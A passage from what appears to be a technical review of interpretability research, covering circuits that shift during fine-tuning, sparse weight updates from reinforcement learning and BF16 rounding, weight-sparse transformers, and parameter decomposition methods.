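Training 800 components worked better than training all of them, but components from the circuit did not do substantially better than random ones. On arithmetic, the researchers also varied the number of components from 500 to 4,000. Accuracy stayed between 71% and 76% for components from the circuit and between 72% and 75% for random ones. They report that the circuit did better at 3,000 to 3,500 components, but that is nearly 80% of the model, which is close to ordinary fine-tuning.

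Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit found before training is out of date by the end. Freezing components hinders training if fine-tuning would have moved a skill into them. They measured the movement by summing the absolute changes in the effects of all edges. For attention components, the total was 1.4 to 1.9 (in the paper's units) on tasks where the model started below 40%, and still 0.8 to 1.1 on examples that it already answered correctly. This fits the idea that a circuit changes more when the base model lacks the skill.

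Some of the measured movement is probably noise. On arithmetic, attention circuits found in the same model from two samples of prompts had edge rankings with a correlation of only 0.45. The paper doesn't report how far apart two such circuits are on the scale used for movement, so it is hard to tell how much of the movement came from training.

A second round of training gives more direct evidence. The researchers fine-tuned the whole model, found the circuit in the fine-tuned model, and used it to choose which components to train in a fresh copy of the base model. On arithmetic, this worked clearly better than using the base model's circuit to choose the components. The finished run therefore contained useful information about where to train, as CircuitLoRA would suggest.

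It is less clear what the model learned in these experiments. Chen and colleagues write that accuracy on arithmetic did not rise above its starting level, but one of their tables lists a 33-point gain for ordinary fine-tuning. If there was no gain, the comparison can only show which restrictions do the least harm, not which weights the model needs to learn arithmetic.

They also argue that earlier localisation work succeeded because of the tasks chosen. They found that MLP components changed less than attention components, and they associate MLP layers with facts and attention with skills. A map made before training should therefore remain more useful for facts than for skills. They tested this with unlearning, which is fine-tuning intended to remove an ability.

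| Ability to remove | Components trained | Success at forgetting | Accuracy on science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology knowledge | Random | 71.6 | 44.1 |
| | Circuit | 73.6 | 45.7 |
| Continuing repeated text | Random | 95.2 | 35.9 |
| | Circuit | 95.5 | 36.7 |

*In per cent. Success at forgetting is 100 minus accuracy on the ability to remove.*

The differences are in the predicted direction, but an advantage of about 2 points on one task and less than 1 on another is weak evidence for a general rule. In the GPT-J experiments, tracing gave almost no guidance even for facts in MLP layers, which is evidence against the rule. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because removing a whole area of knowledge by training hundreds of components is a different problem from replacing one fact in a few layers.

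### Forecasting the circuit after training

*Beyond Static Interpretability* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes a way to forecast the later circuit if the base model's circuit is out of date. All three authors also worked on *Navigating by Old Maps*, so the two studies are not independent.

Their method starts from attribution patching, which estimates the importance of an activation a as

score(a) = (a on the normal prompt − a on the corrupted prompt) × gradient of the output with respect to a

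They then run a very short trial fine-tuning, with 1% of the training examples, one pass and 1% of the usual learning rate. If B is the base model's weights and d is the small change the trial makes, they assume that full fine-tuning would move the weights roughly K times as far in the same direction. The forecast is

score at B + K · ½ · (slope at B + slope at B + K·d)

where the slope is how fast the score changes per step of size d. This is the trapezoidal rule, which multiplies the average of the first and last slopes by the distance. Since nobody knows the right K in advance, the researchers average the forecast over ten values.

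The version of the four-weight network in which u2 and v2 both start at 0.1 shows why this could help. With (6, 7) as the normal input and (2, 3) as the corrupted one, h1 scores 4 × 1 = 4 and h2 scores 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, so h2 looks irrelevant. A trial step that moves both weights to 0.11 raises the score of h2 to only 0.048. But the slope of that score is 0.008 per step at the start and would be 0.08 after 90 such steps, when both weights reach 1. The average of these two slopes is 0.044, so the forecast for K = 90 is 0.04 + 90 × 0.044 = 4, which is the score of h2 in the fully tuned network. With K = 45, the average slope is 0.026 and the forecast is 1.21, so a good forecast depends heavily on K.

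One could get the same number more simply by multiplying the trial update by K, adding it to the base model and running attribution patching on the result. The slope is the derivative of the score, so adding it up along the path from B to B + K·d gives the score in the model at the end of the path. Chen, Zhu and Wang compare their forecast with attribution in the trial model, where K is 1, but not with attribution in the model with the larger update.

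### How good the forecast is

To test the forecast, they fully fine-tuned Mistral-7B on four tasks, ranked its components, and counted how many of the top 50 each method had found.

| Task | Base model | Model after trial | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a repeated pattern | 22% | 18% | 28% |
| Pronoun gender | 18% | 22% | 36% |
| Indirect object identification | 20% | 22% | 32% |
| Naming the next parameter in a code description | 24% | 22% | 28% |

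The base model's list thus contains 9 to 12 of the 50 components that matter most after training, and the forecast contains 14 to 18. *Beyond Static Interpretability* gives no total number of components, but in *Navigating by Old Maps*, 3,000 to 3,500 units of the same kind make up nearly 80% of the total, which implies a total of about 4,000. Two random lists of 50 would then overlap by 50/4,000, or about 1.3%, on average. The base model's list has roughly 14 to 19 times that overlap, so it is still far from useless after training.

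As with other overlap scores, random lists may be too weak a baseline. If the top 50 for every task came from the same 250 components, two unrelated lists would overlap by 20%. This is plausible because Li and Subramani found that circuits for different tasks share most of their nodes. Comparing with the top 50 for another task would help to settle it.

The best possible score is also unknown. Two full fine-tuning runs with different random seeds might produce different top 50s, and the paper doesn't report how much they overlap. If they shared only 40%, a forecast that scored 36% would be close to the best possible.

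A more serious problem is that the published overlaps are partly a fit to the result they are meant to predict. The researchers found the useful range of K for each task by checking which values gave the most overlap with the fully tuned model. The range was about 10 to 80 for tasks that the base model could hardly do and 0 to 10 for tasks that it could mostly do. An engineer could now use these ranges as a rule of thumb. The paper also describes a small network that predicts K, but the researchers trained it on the same kind of overlap.

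The reference list is an estimate too. Chen, Zhu and Wang ranked the tuned model's components with attribution patching, the approximation that the forecast extends, so errors common to both would raise the overlap. Different attribution methods can also give very different estimates for the same model. The circuits from the two methods that Li and Subramani compared shared about 37% of their nodes, assuming the circuits were the same size. That is only slightly more than the best overlap in the table.

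### Better training as evidence of a mechanism

Chen, Zhu and Wang also used each ranking to decide how to train the model. In one version, they trained only the top 20% of individual weights. In the other, they used LoRA and gave higher-scoring components a higher LoRA rank. The table shows the results for arithmetic with numbers of two to five digits.

| Basis for the choice | Top 20% of weights | LoRA ranks |
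|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7 | 71.8 |
| Random | 43.8 | 76.4 |
| Base model | 55.8 | 83.5 |
| Model after trial | 87.2 | 99.6 |
| Forecast | 98.8 | 100 |

*Accuracy in per cent on multiple-choice questions, Mistral-7B.*

The forecast did best, and the researchers report that its lead grew with longer numbers and more steps. The base model's ranking also beat random choice by 7 to 12 points, but the two were about equal in *Navigating by Old Maps*. The studies used different search methods and trained different shares of the model, and only the earlier one trained on a second task in these comparisons, so it isn't clear which difference matters.

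Full training scored 15.7% on questions with seven options, where guessing would score about 14%. The model evidently failed to learn the task, perhaps because the learning rate was wrong for full training. Training a random fifth of the weights scored much higher, so part of the benefit in every row comes from changing fewer weights, regardless of which ones.

The trial model's row is the most informative. Its ranking overlapped with the fully tuned model's by 18% to 22%, no better than the base model's 18% to 24%. Yet it was far better than the base model's ranking for choosing which weights to train and, with LoRA, almost as good as the forecast. This suggests that a ranking can help choose which weights to train even if it doesn't closely match the final circuit, but the evidence is only suggestive because the overlaps and accuracies come from different tasks. A ranking that uses gradients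 from the new task may simply favour weights that learn it quickly.

The bias terms in RoBERTa show the same gap more clearly. Training them alone can teach the model a skill that ordinary fine-tuning stores in other weights.

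## Sparse weight changes from reinforcement learning

Researchers had to train a mask to find a small set of weights that carried a skill in RoBERTa, and for single tasks learned with AdamW they also needed a penalty. Reinforcement learning seems to produce a sparse update without either. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and the optimizer makes high-scoring answers more likely. Supervised fine-tuning instead teaches the model to reproduce supplied answers.

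*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) compares ten public models before and after reinforcement learning. The training left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights effectively unchanged, so the researchers describe the updated part as 5% to 30% of the model. Supervised fine-tuning changed 85% to 94% of the weights in the models they checked.

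The ten models were trained with seven algorithms. PPO, GRPO and PRIME use answers that the model writes during training. DPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO usually use a fixed collection of better and worse answers, and not everyone would call them reinforcement learning.

### What counts as a change

Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as changed only if it had moved by more than 0.00001. The models they studied store their weights in BF16, a 16-bit format with two to three significant digits. In this format, a weight smaller than about 0.002 can move to the next available value without crossing that threshold. How much the choice of tolerance affects the number of weights counted as changed varies widely between models, from hardly at all to a great deal.

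| Model | Algorithm | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00001 | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| Eurus 7B | KTO | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Tulu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2% | 87.6% |

Even 5% of the weights is 500 times the density of the RoBERTa grafts. The two figures also measure different things, because a graft keeps only the changes the task needs, while this count includes every change above the tolerance.

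To test whether training these weights alone was enough, the researchers returned to the starting model and repeated the training with all the other weights frozen. The restricted models did slightly better than the originals, averaging 41.9% instead of 40.3% on reasoning and science questions with DPO, and 72.2% instead of 69.8% on maths with PRIME. As with CircuitLoRA, identifying the weights first requires a full training run.

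Mukherjee and colleagues also describe the restricted and original models as nearly identical, because 94.0% of their weights matched with DPO and 90.5% with PRIME. Most of these matches are automatic, since weights outside the list were frozen in one run and hardly moved in the other. If the PRIME run changed about 20% of the weights, as they report for this algorithm, 80% would match for this reason, and only about half of the weights that were free to move would have ended up with the same values. All the weights match at a tolerance of 0.0001, but many weights in the untrained model might match at that tolerance too.

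Different runs tended to change the same weights. Two DPO runs that differed only in random seed each changed 36.7% of the weights, and 60.5% of the weights changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 36.7% expected by chance. When the data, seed and algorithm all differed, the larger set of changed weights contained 59.1% of the smaller set, versus 23.0% expected by chance.

### Few entries, many directions

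Nearly every matrix in every layer contains a similar share of these changes, so a circuit made of every component with a changed weight would be almost the whole model. The LayerNorm weights were the only ones that hardly changed, although masks in RoBERTa often selected them.

The changes are not simple in another sense either. The rank of a change to a matrix is the number of independent directions in which it can move the matrix's output. Mukherjee and colleagues found average ranks of 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum in the four models they report. Two changes to a matrix with three rows and three columns show how an update can be sparse without having a low rank (semicolons separate the rows):

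S = [1 0 0; 0 1 0; 0 0 1]

R = [1 1 1; 1 1 1; 1 1 1]

For an input (x1, x2, x3), S adds x1 to the first output, x2 to the second and x3 to the third. R adds x1 + x2 + x3 to all three. S therefore alters only three of the nine entries but has rank 3, the maximum, while R alters every entry and has rank 1. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a change like S would alter 0.024% of the entries and still have full rank. LoRA produces changes like R, which have low rank but can alter every entry.

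A high-rank weight change doesn't prove that the new skill is complicated, because rank counts tiny directions as well as large ones, and the model may need only a few of them. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a report that rank-1 LoRA can match full training in reinforcement learning.

### How much of the sparsity is rounding

Mukherjee and colleagues thought that most of the unchanged weights had received no gradient, and attributed the sparsity mainly to training on text close to what the model would already write. Later work instead suggests that the cause is rounding in the BF16 number format. Neighbouring BF16 values differ by roughly 1/128 of a weight's size, so rounding erases changes smaller than about 1/256 of it.

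In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) measured gradients and updates in five models trained on maths with GRPO. About 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the BF16 weights stayed the same. The optimizer keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights, in which small changes can add up. At the study's learning rate of 0.000003, Adam moves a weight by roughly that amount per step, so only weights smaller than about 0.0008 can change in BF16 after a single step. A weight of 0.02 would need about 26 steps in the same direction.

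Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested this most directly in *RL's Razor*. They repeated the same training in 32-bit precision and got a model that performed identically, but its update was not sparse. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) likewise reports that sparsity is weak in 32-bit formats and strongest in 8-bit ones.

Rounding can also turn a dense, low-rank change into a sparse one of full rank. Suppose a matrix has 0.25 on its diagonal and 1 everywhere else, and training adds 0.002 to every entry. That change has rank one. In BF16, the entries at 0.25 move up by one step, about 0.00195, while the entries at 1 don't change because the next value is 0.0078 away. The stored change is nonzero only on the diagonal, so it has full rank. The rank of a rounded update is therefore a poor guide to the rank of the change made in training, although Shenfeld and colleagues report full-rank updates for every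 algorithm they tried.

The size of the weights may also explain why LayerNorm hardly changed. LayerNorm weights tend to be much larger than the entries of other matrices, so they need larger changes to cross a rounding threshold.

Weight changes that BF16 rounding hides can affect a model's behavior. In *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, Gao and Gao (2026) tested a model on 64 logic puzzles. The 32-bit version's accuracy rose from 17% to 84% after one training step, while the BF16 version stayed at 19% over three steps. A jump that large after one step probably reflects a change in how the model answers rather than newly learned logic, but a comparison of BF16 weights would miss the changes that caused it.

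Still, when researchers test a model in BF16, changes that exist only in the 32-bit copy cannot affect its score, so the changes visible in BF16 must be enough to produce any improvement. A sparse change can therefore improve the model, even though the rounding explanation undermines the claim that reinforcement learning leaves most weights unchanged.

### Learning rate, optimizer and the choice of weights

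If rounding causes the sparsity, larger steps should remove it. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, the sparsity largely disappeared. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) reports a similar effect in distillation, where one model learns from another. There, 85% to 90% of the weights stayed the same at the lower learning rate, and 52% to 60% at the higher one. Training on the model's own answers gave no sparser updates than training on other answers.

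This weakens the original explanation. Mukherjee and colleagues found that supervised training on a model's own correct answers left 91% of its weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged. But they relied partly on public models, so the runs they compared may have differed in learning rate as well as in data.

The optimizer has an even larger effect. In *Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), plain SGD left 99.99% of the weights in Qwen3-8B unchanged after training on maths, while AdamW left 91.3% unchanged. The two models had almost the same average score, 55.8 and 55.6 with shorter answers. SGD's update is about as sparse as the RoBERTa grafts, without any search for a mask. Its effective rank was also lower, 26 compared with 88, but the update was still spread across the layers. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute part of the difference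 to AdamW adapting the step size for each weight.

Zhu and colleagues accept that BF16 exaggerates the sparsity but argue that rounding can't fully explain it, because the training software accumulates changes in 32 bits. In their view, the pre-trained model biases updates towards particular weights, and rounding hides the smaller changes elsewhere. They counted a weight as unchanged only if its BF16 value was the same before and after training, and found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 19% after supervised fine-tuning.

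Five models were trained from the same starting point with different data and algorithms. In one layer, their changed weights had an intersection over union of 0.55 to 0.60, depending on the matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. The changes formed stripes along the rows of the query, key and value matrices and the columns of the output matrices. Each such row or column usually corresponds to one internal channel of an attention head, so the stripes suggest that some channels changed more than others.

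However, weight size could explain much of this overlap. Small weights cross a rounding threshold more easily in every run, and Zhu and colleagues found more visible changes among small weights than chance would predict. Suppose 39% of the weights were too large to change visibly in either of the two DPO runs that differed only in seed. If each run's visible changes fell at random among the remaining weights, the expected overlap would be about 60%, which is what Mukherjee and colleagues observed.

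Zhu and colleagues tested whether the pre-trained weights steer the updates by rotating some matrices in a way that preserved the model's function, then repeating the training. The overlap between the weights that changed in this run and those that changed in an ordinary run fell to chance in the rotated layers and stayed high in the others. This shows that the pattern of changes depends on how the model stores its computation. The test doesn't separate steering from rounding, because rotating a matrix also changes which of its entries are small. A better test would be to repeat the comparison with 32-bit weights and check which weights moved furthest.

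### Edge scores before and after reinforcement learning

Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, looked at activations instead. They compared four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters, before and after training with GRPO, PPO or DPO. Both models in a pair answered the same questions, and the researchers kept those that both got right with answers of similar length. They treated each attention block and MLP layer as a node and used a form of edge attribution patching to estimate the effect of setting an edge to zero:

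score = −(gradient of the loss at the receiver's input) · (sender's output)

The loss is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to its own answer. Zhang and colleagues then summarized the edge scores with three statistics. Intensity is the average absolute score, complexity is the entropy of the score distribution, and kurtosis is high when a few edges have extreme scores.

| Model | Training | Intensity (× 10,000) | Complexity | Kurtosis |
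|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math | GRPO | 5.76 → 6.52 | 0.14 → 0.32 | 402 → 249 |
| Mistral | PPO | 3.01 → 3.60 | 0.17 → 0.27 | 316 → 218 |
| Distilled Qwen | GRPO | 6.71 → 7.72 | 0.16 → 0.26 | 766 → 560 |
| Qwen2.5 | DPO | 4.94 → 4.90 | 0.11 → 0.13 | 781 → 673 |

*Results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The scores cover the start of each answer, up to half the average length (a tenth for Distilled Qwen).*

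After PPO or GRPO, the average edge mattered more and the scores were less concentrated in a few edges. There were exceptions when the researchers used only the first few tokens of an answer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning activates more pathways and makes their use more varied. They suggest that writing many different answers during training forces the model to use connections it had rarely used.

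The rise in intensity is weaker evidence for this than the fall in kurtosis. A larger gradient would raise every score without bringing any new pathway into use, and the models also processed different texts, because each was given its own answer. Kurtosis does not change when all the scores grow by the same factor. *Control-Diverse Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) later found higher intensity and lower kurtosis in all 12 combinations of method and domain, but the result for complexity did not replicate.

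These summaries don't identify a circuit. Zhang and colleagues did not select a set of edges and test whether it could do the task alone, so a flatter distribution may mean that more edges contribute or only that the strongest ones contribute less.

Two of the pairs, DeepSeek-Math and Mistral, also appear in the weight study by Mukherjee and colleagues. Intensity rose by 13% in DeepSeek-Math and by 20% in Mistral. Which of the two had more changed weights depends on the tolerance. At the looser tolerance, 31% of the weights had changed in DeepSeek-Math and 19% in Mistral, but at the stricter one the figures were 32% and 48%. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that fewer weight changes can have a larger effect on activations.

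DPO left 81% and 95% of the weights unchanged in two Tulu models, much as PPO and GRPO did elsewhere, but Zhang and colleagues found no consistent rise in intensity in their DPO model. Edge scores may therefore show a difference between training methods that a count of changed weights misses, although the two studies used different DPO models.

Edge scores can't show where training changed the model. An edge's score depends on the sender's output and on everything that happens after it, so the score can rise even if the weights at both ends are unchanged. The scores also cover only what the model does on maths questions, while comparing weights needs no prompts and includes changes that affect other tasks. One could connect the two kinds of evidence in DeepSeek-Math by restoring the changed weights to their earlier values, one component at a time, and measuring accuracy and edge scores again.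 Both versions of the model are public, so the experiment would require no training.

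## Models trained so that few weights make up a circuit

Reinforcement learning may visibly change only a few of a model's weights, but each of these still acts together with thousands that stayed the same. We can tell what mechanism a set of weights implements only when we know what the numbers at both ends of each weight represent and few other weights feed into the same numbers. The four-weight network meets both conditions, so we can easily see from its weights that it adds. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained language models that come much closer to meeting them than ordinary ones do (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025).

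### Training with most weights at zero

The models resemble GPT-2 and were trained on Python code. After each training step, the researchers kept the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually kept fewer entries, until about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. The set of nonzero weights could change during training because the optimizer still calculated gradients for the weights at zero.

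In these models, a node is a single neuron or a single channel (one entry in the list of numbers that a head or the residual stream carries). Every nonzero weight is an edge between two nodes, so a circuit is also a set of weights. In most of the circuits described so far, edges had no weights of their own.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one, it must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they trained a mask over nodes with a penalty on its size, much as in subnetwork probing. They froze each removed node at its average activation over the training text and looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer. They preferred averages to patching because patching misses anything the two prompts share, such as the variable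 name the model has to copy in one task.

Circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in dense models with a similar loss on the training data. Part of this difference comes from how the researchers counted edges. They searched for circuits by removing nodes, then counted every nonzero weight between the remaining nodes as an edge. If ten neurons read from ten channels, a dense model has 100 edges between them, even if the task needs only a few. Gao and colleagues say that removing edges directly would be ideal, and doing so might narrow the gap.

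Training and running the sparse models takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability. If the total number of weights is fixed, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Making the model larger improves both the circuits and the predictions, but the researchers had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect the method to fully explain the most capable models.

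### A circuit of nine weights

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine edges. It uses two neurons in the first MLP layer and one attention head in layer 10. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) describes one neuron, with output a, as responding to double quotes and the other, with output b, as responding to single quotes.

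| Weights | Connection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Token embedding to the two neurons | a = 1 at an opening double quote, b = 1 at an opening single quote |
| 4 | Neurons to two residual channels | Detector d = a + b, type t = a − b |
| 1 | Detector channel to the head's key | Marks the opening quote as the token to attend to |
| 1 | Type channel to the head's value | +1 for a double quote, −1 for a single one |
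| 1 | Head's output to the residual stream | Favours the matching closing quote |

*This division of the nine weights is a reconstruction from the descriptions of the nodes, with sizes simplified to 1.*

At the last token, the head's query is a constant, q. The share of attention that token i receives is

exp(q · dᵢ) / sum over all tokens j of exp(q · dⱼ)

If q is 10 and there are 50 other tokens, the opening quote receives 99.8% of the attention, and the head's output is close to +1 or −1, depending on the type of quote. Without the weight into the key, the head would spread its attention evenly, and the signal would shrink to about 2% of its size. Reversing the sign of the weight into the value should make the model choose the wrong closing quote. Nobody could make such predictions from a list of the 8,500 weights in a RoBERTa graft.

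The researchers confirmed a prediction based on another circuit, which determines whether the model closes one list or two. The circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far. Two brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but two among 200 give only 0.01. The model should therefore fail on long nested lists, and it did, as did dense models of similar ability. This is strong evidence for the explanation because the prediction held on inputs longer than those in the original task.

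The bracket circuit is less isolated from the rest of the network than the string circuit. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the simplified description leaves out another 59 nodes with 1,217 more edges. The string circuit's components have only 41 edges in total, including the nine in the circuit.

A readable circuit may also differ from the one the model uses. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) replicates the main results but presents evidence that the pruned circuits do not match the model's computations. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not meet a stricter standard, which requires replacing supposedly irrelevant activations with values from other texts instead of averages. In early tests, they found this standard much harder to meet.

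### Whether a single weight has one use

The string circuit explains what nine weights do in one task, but the same weights may do something else on other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested whether one short rule could predict where a weight matters across text like the model's training data. They sampled nonzero weights from the MLP layers and tested each one separately:

1. Set the weight to zero and measure how much the model's predictions change at each token.
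2. Give the places with the largest changes to another language model, which writes 100 candidate rules as short Python functions. A rule might pick out the words "import" and "from".
3. Remove the weight everywhere except where the rule applies, then everywhere except where it does not.
4. Keep the rule with the best score.

Let L be the loss of the intact model and L₀ the loss with the weight removed everywhere. If restoring the weight at a chosen set of places gives a loss of Lᵣ, the share of the damage repaired is

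recovery = (L₀ − Lᵣ) / (L₀ − L)

Under a good rule, restoring the weight repairs a large share of the damage (the recovery) where the rule applies and a small share elsewhere. The rule's score is the smaller of the recovery where it applies and one minus the recovery elsewhere. For example, a recovery of 90% where the rule applies and 20% elsewhere gives a score of 0.8. The weight passes if the rule scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of the tokens. A random rule that covers half of the tokens would score only about 0.5.

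The language model could still find a rule that fits one sample of text by chance, so the researchers tested each chosen rule on new text, first on one sample and then on ten more.

| Model | Original text | One new sample | Reliable over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
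| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

*Percentage of sampled nonzero weights that pass.*

The paper's abstract gives the share for sparse models as 12% to 31%, which matches none of these columns. The last column is the safest guide, and it gives about 10% to 15%. Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training data. Of these two, the sparse model has a share about six times the dense model's. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the shares by up to 30 points but not the order of the models.

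Some weights fail only because the rules are too simple. For example, one weight in the string circuit keeps the model from closing a string too early. The best rule that used only the current token scored −0.98, but a rule that could use the previous eight tokens scored 0.83, because whether a quotation mark opens or closes a string depends on what came before it.

Weights can also be more specific than the neurons they feed. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds to numbers, but its nine input weights have different rules, including separate rules for one-, two- and three-digit numbers.

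As Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out, a rule predicts when a weight matters, but not what it computes. A weight that encourages a closing quote and one that prevents it could have the same rule. Testing weights one at a time can also miss weights that compensate for each other.

### Why dense models are harder to read

A dense model can represent more features than it has channels by giving each feature a direction that spans several channels, an arrangement known as superposition. Three features can share two channels if their directions are

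A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

A neuron that detects A can read the first channel with a weight of 1. It receives 1 when only A is present, −0.5 when only B or only C is present, and 0.5 when A and B occur together. The same weight carries information about all three features, so no single rule fits it well. Weight-sparse training avoids this interference by making interactions rare, but *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, an essay on this approach, calls the cost of training "terrible".

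A skill may also be spread over many components. If 100 heads each contribute 1% of the evidence for an answer, removing any one of them has little effect. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025), which Gao and colleagues cite for its use of pruning to locate skills, calls this problem nonlocality in its subtitle. A mask that lists individual weights or heads describes such a skill poorly, even if it reproduces the behaviour.

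Dense models may be easier to read one neuron at a time. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe activations as sparsely as the features found by sparse autoencoders, networks trained to re-express activations with few active features. But a neuron with a clear role can depend on many small weights.

### Sparse attention with dense weights

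A model can have small circuits without having sparse weights. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, took finished models and trained them further to use fewer attention edges. An edge here is a link through which a head moves information from one token to another. Each link has a gate that is open with probability

σ(query of the receiving token · key of the sending token)

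A closed gate blocks the link completely. Training minimised the expected number of open gates while holding the loss close to a target just above the original model's. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention edges, and OLMo-7B kept 0.44%.

Draye and colleagues then ranked heads and edges by patching and kept enough of them to explain 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. These circuits had 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges and 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads than the original models' circuits. For example, GPT-2's circuit for continuing a repeated string of letters shrank from 61 heads to nine.

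Training closed more than 99% of the gates, so some reduction in edges was almost inevitable. The smaller number of heads is better evidence that the computation became more concentrated, because training did not remove whole heads. However, the new circuits describe the retrained models, and the original models may have done the same tasks in a more diffuse way. The weight matrices stayed dense, so the mechanism is no easier to read from single weights than before.

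### Splitting weights into parts

Parameter decomposition looks for readable parts in an existing dense model. Instead of selecting some entries of a weight matrix, it writes the matrix as a sum of simpler matrices. Take

W = [2 1; 1 2]

which is the sum of

P = [1.5 1.5; 1.5 1.5]

Q = [0.5 −0.5; −0.5 0.5]

On the input (1, 1), P gives (3, 3) and Q gives (0, 0). On (1, −1), P gives (0, 0) and Q gives (1, −1). Only one part gives a nonzero output on each input, but both parts contribute to all four entries of W. No weight mask could separate them, because a mask must assign each entry entirely to one part or the other.

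*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) gives criteria for a good decomposition. The parts should add up to the original weights, each part should be simple, and each input should need as few parts as possible. Removing any combination of the parts an input does not need should leave the output unchanged. Testing combinations matters because two parts could cancel each other out, so that removing both would leave the output unchanged even though removing just one would change it.

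Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) pursues these aims by estimating how much each part contributes to the output and penalising the use of many parts on one input. Its parts can span the whole model, so storing each one takes as much memory as the model itself. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) reduces the cost by splitting each matrix into rank-one parts, which read one direction and write another. It also learns an importance g between 0 and 1 for each part on each input, and tests the parts by multiplying them by

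m = g + (1 − g) · r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with g = 1 stays intact, while a part with g = 0 may shrink by any amount. Training rewards low importance values, as long as the model's output survives these random removals and the parts still sum to the original weights.

Random removals can miss the most damaging combinations, so Bushnaq and colleagues searched for those deliberately. They applied this version, VPD, to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Many of the parts in its attention layers spanned several heads, which supports the idea that a head is often the wrong unit of analysis. They also used the parts to trace how the model closes brackets and to edit by hand how it predicts emotions.

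A matrix has many decompositions, and the best one depends on the inputs. If W received only (1, 0) and (0, 1), splitting it into its two columns would be better than using P and Q. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) therefore tie each part to a feature in the activations. They tested one matrix in each of three models, the largest being Qwen-3-8B. In Gemma-2-2B, a language model judge could pick out the text that did not belong to a part 62% of the time. For VPD's parts, it did so 20% of the time, the same as guessing.

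### Sparse Weight Decomposition

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, look for parts that have few connections. They replace a matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices, A and B, chosen to minimise

average of ‖hW − hAB‖² over sample activations h

with a limit on the total number of nonzero entries in A and B. Each column of A, together with the matching row of B, forms a unit that reads from a few channels and writes to a few others. The researchers rank these units by their estimated effect on a task and build a circuit from the highest-ranked ones.

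Yan and colleagues replaced single matrices in GPT-2 and in Qwen models with up to 27 billion parameters. The replacements were as accurate as those from other methods but needed less than 1% of the data, and the circuits had fewer edges. As with the sparse models, counting edges favours the method that makes connections sparse. A dense unit in the GPT-2 matrix they replaced has 3,840 edges, so even a circuit with one such unit looks large. They also report needing fewer units, which is a fairer comparison.

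Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 was harder because the errors accumulated. The loss was 3.90, and training the remaining nonzero values on ordinary text lowered it to 3.44. A model trained to be sparse from the start, with the same number of nonzero weights, reached 3.45 but needed about 140 times as much text. Both models still kept about 32% of their weights, far more than the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues. The extra training rewarded good predictions rather than agreement with GPT-2, so the retrained model may compute some answers differently.

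### Applying these methods to an update

None of these studies decomposes a fine-tuning update. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai propose, as future work, combining their method with comparisons of activations before and after fine-tuning. Yan and colleagues likewise suggest applying a data-free version of their method at every training step.

Such a decomposition would be a natural extension of grafting. Write the update D as a sum of parts P₁, P₂ and so on. With B now standing for the base model's weights again, the weights used on input x would be

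B + g₁(x) · P₁ + g₂(x) · P₂ + …

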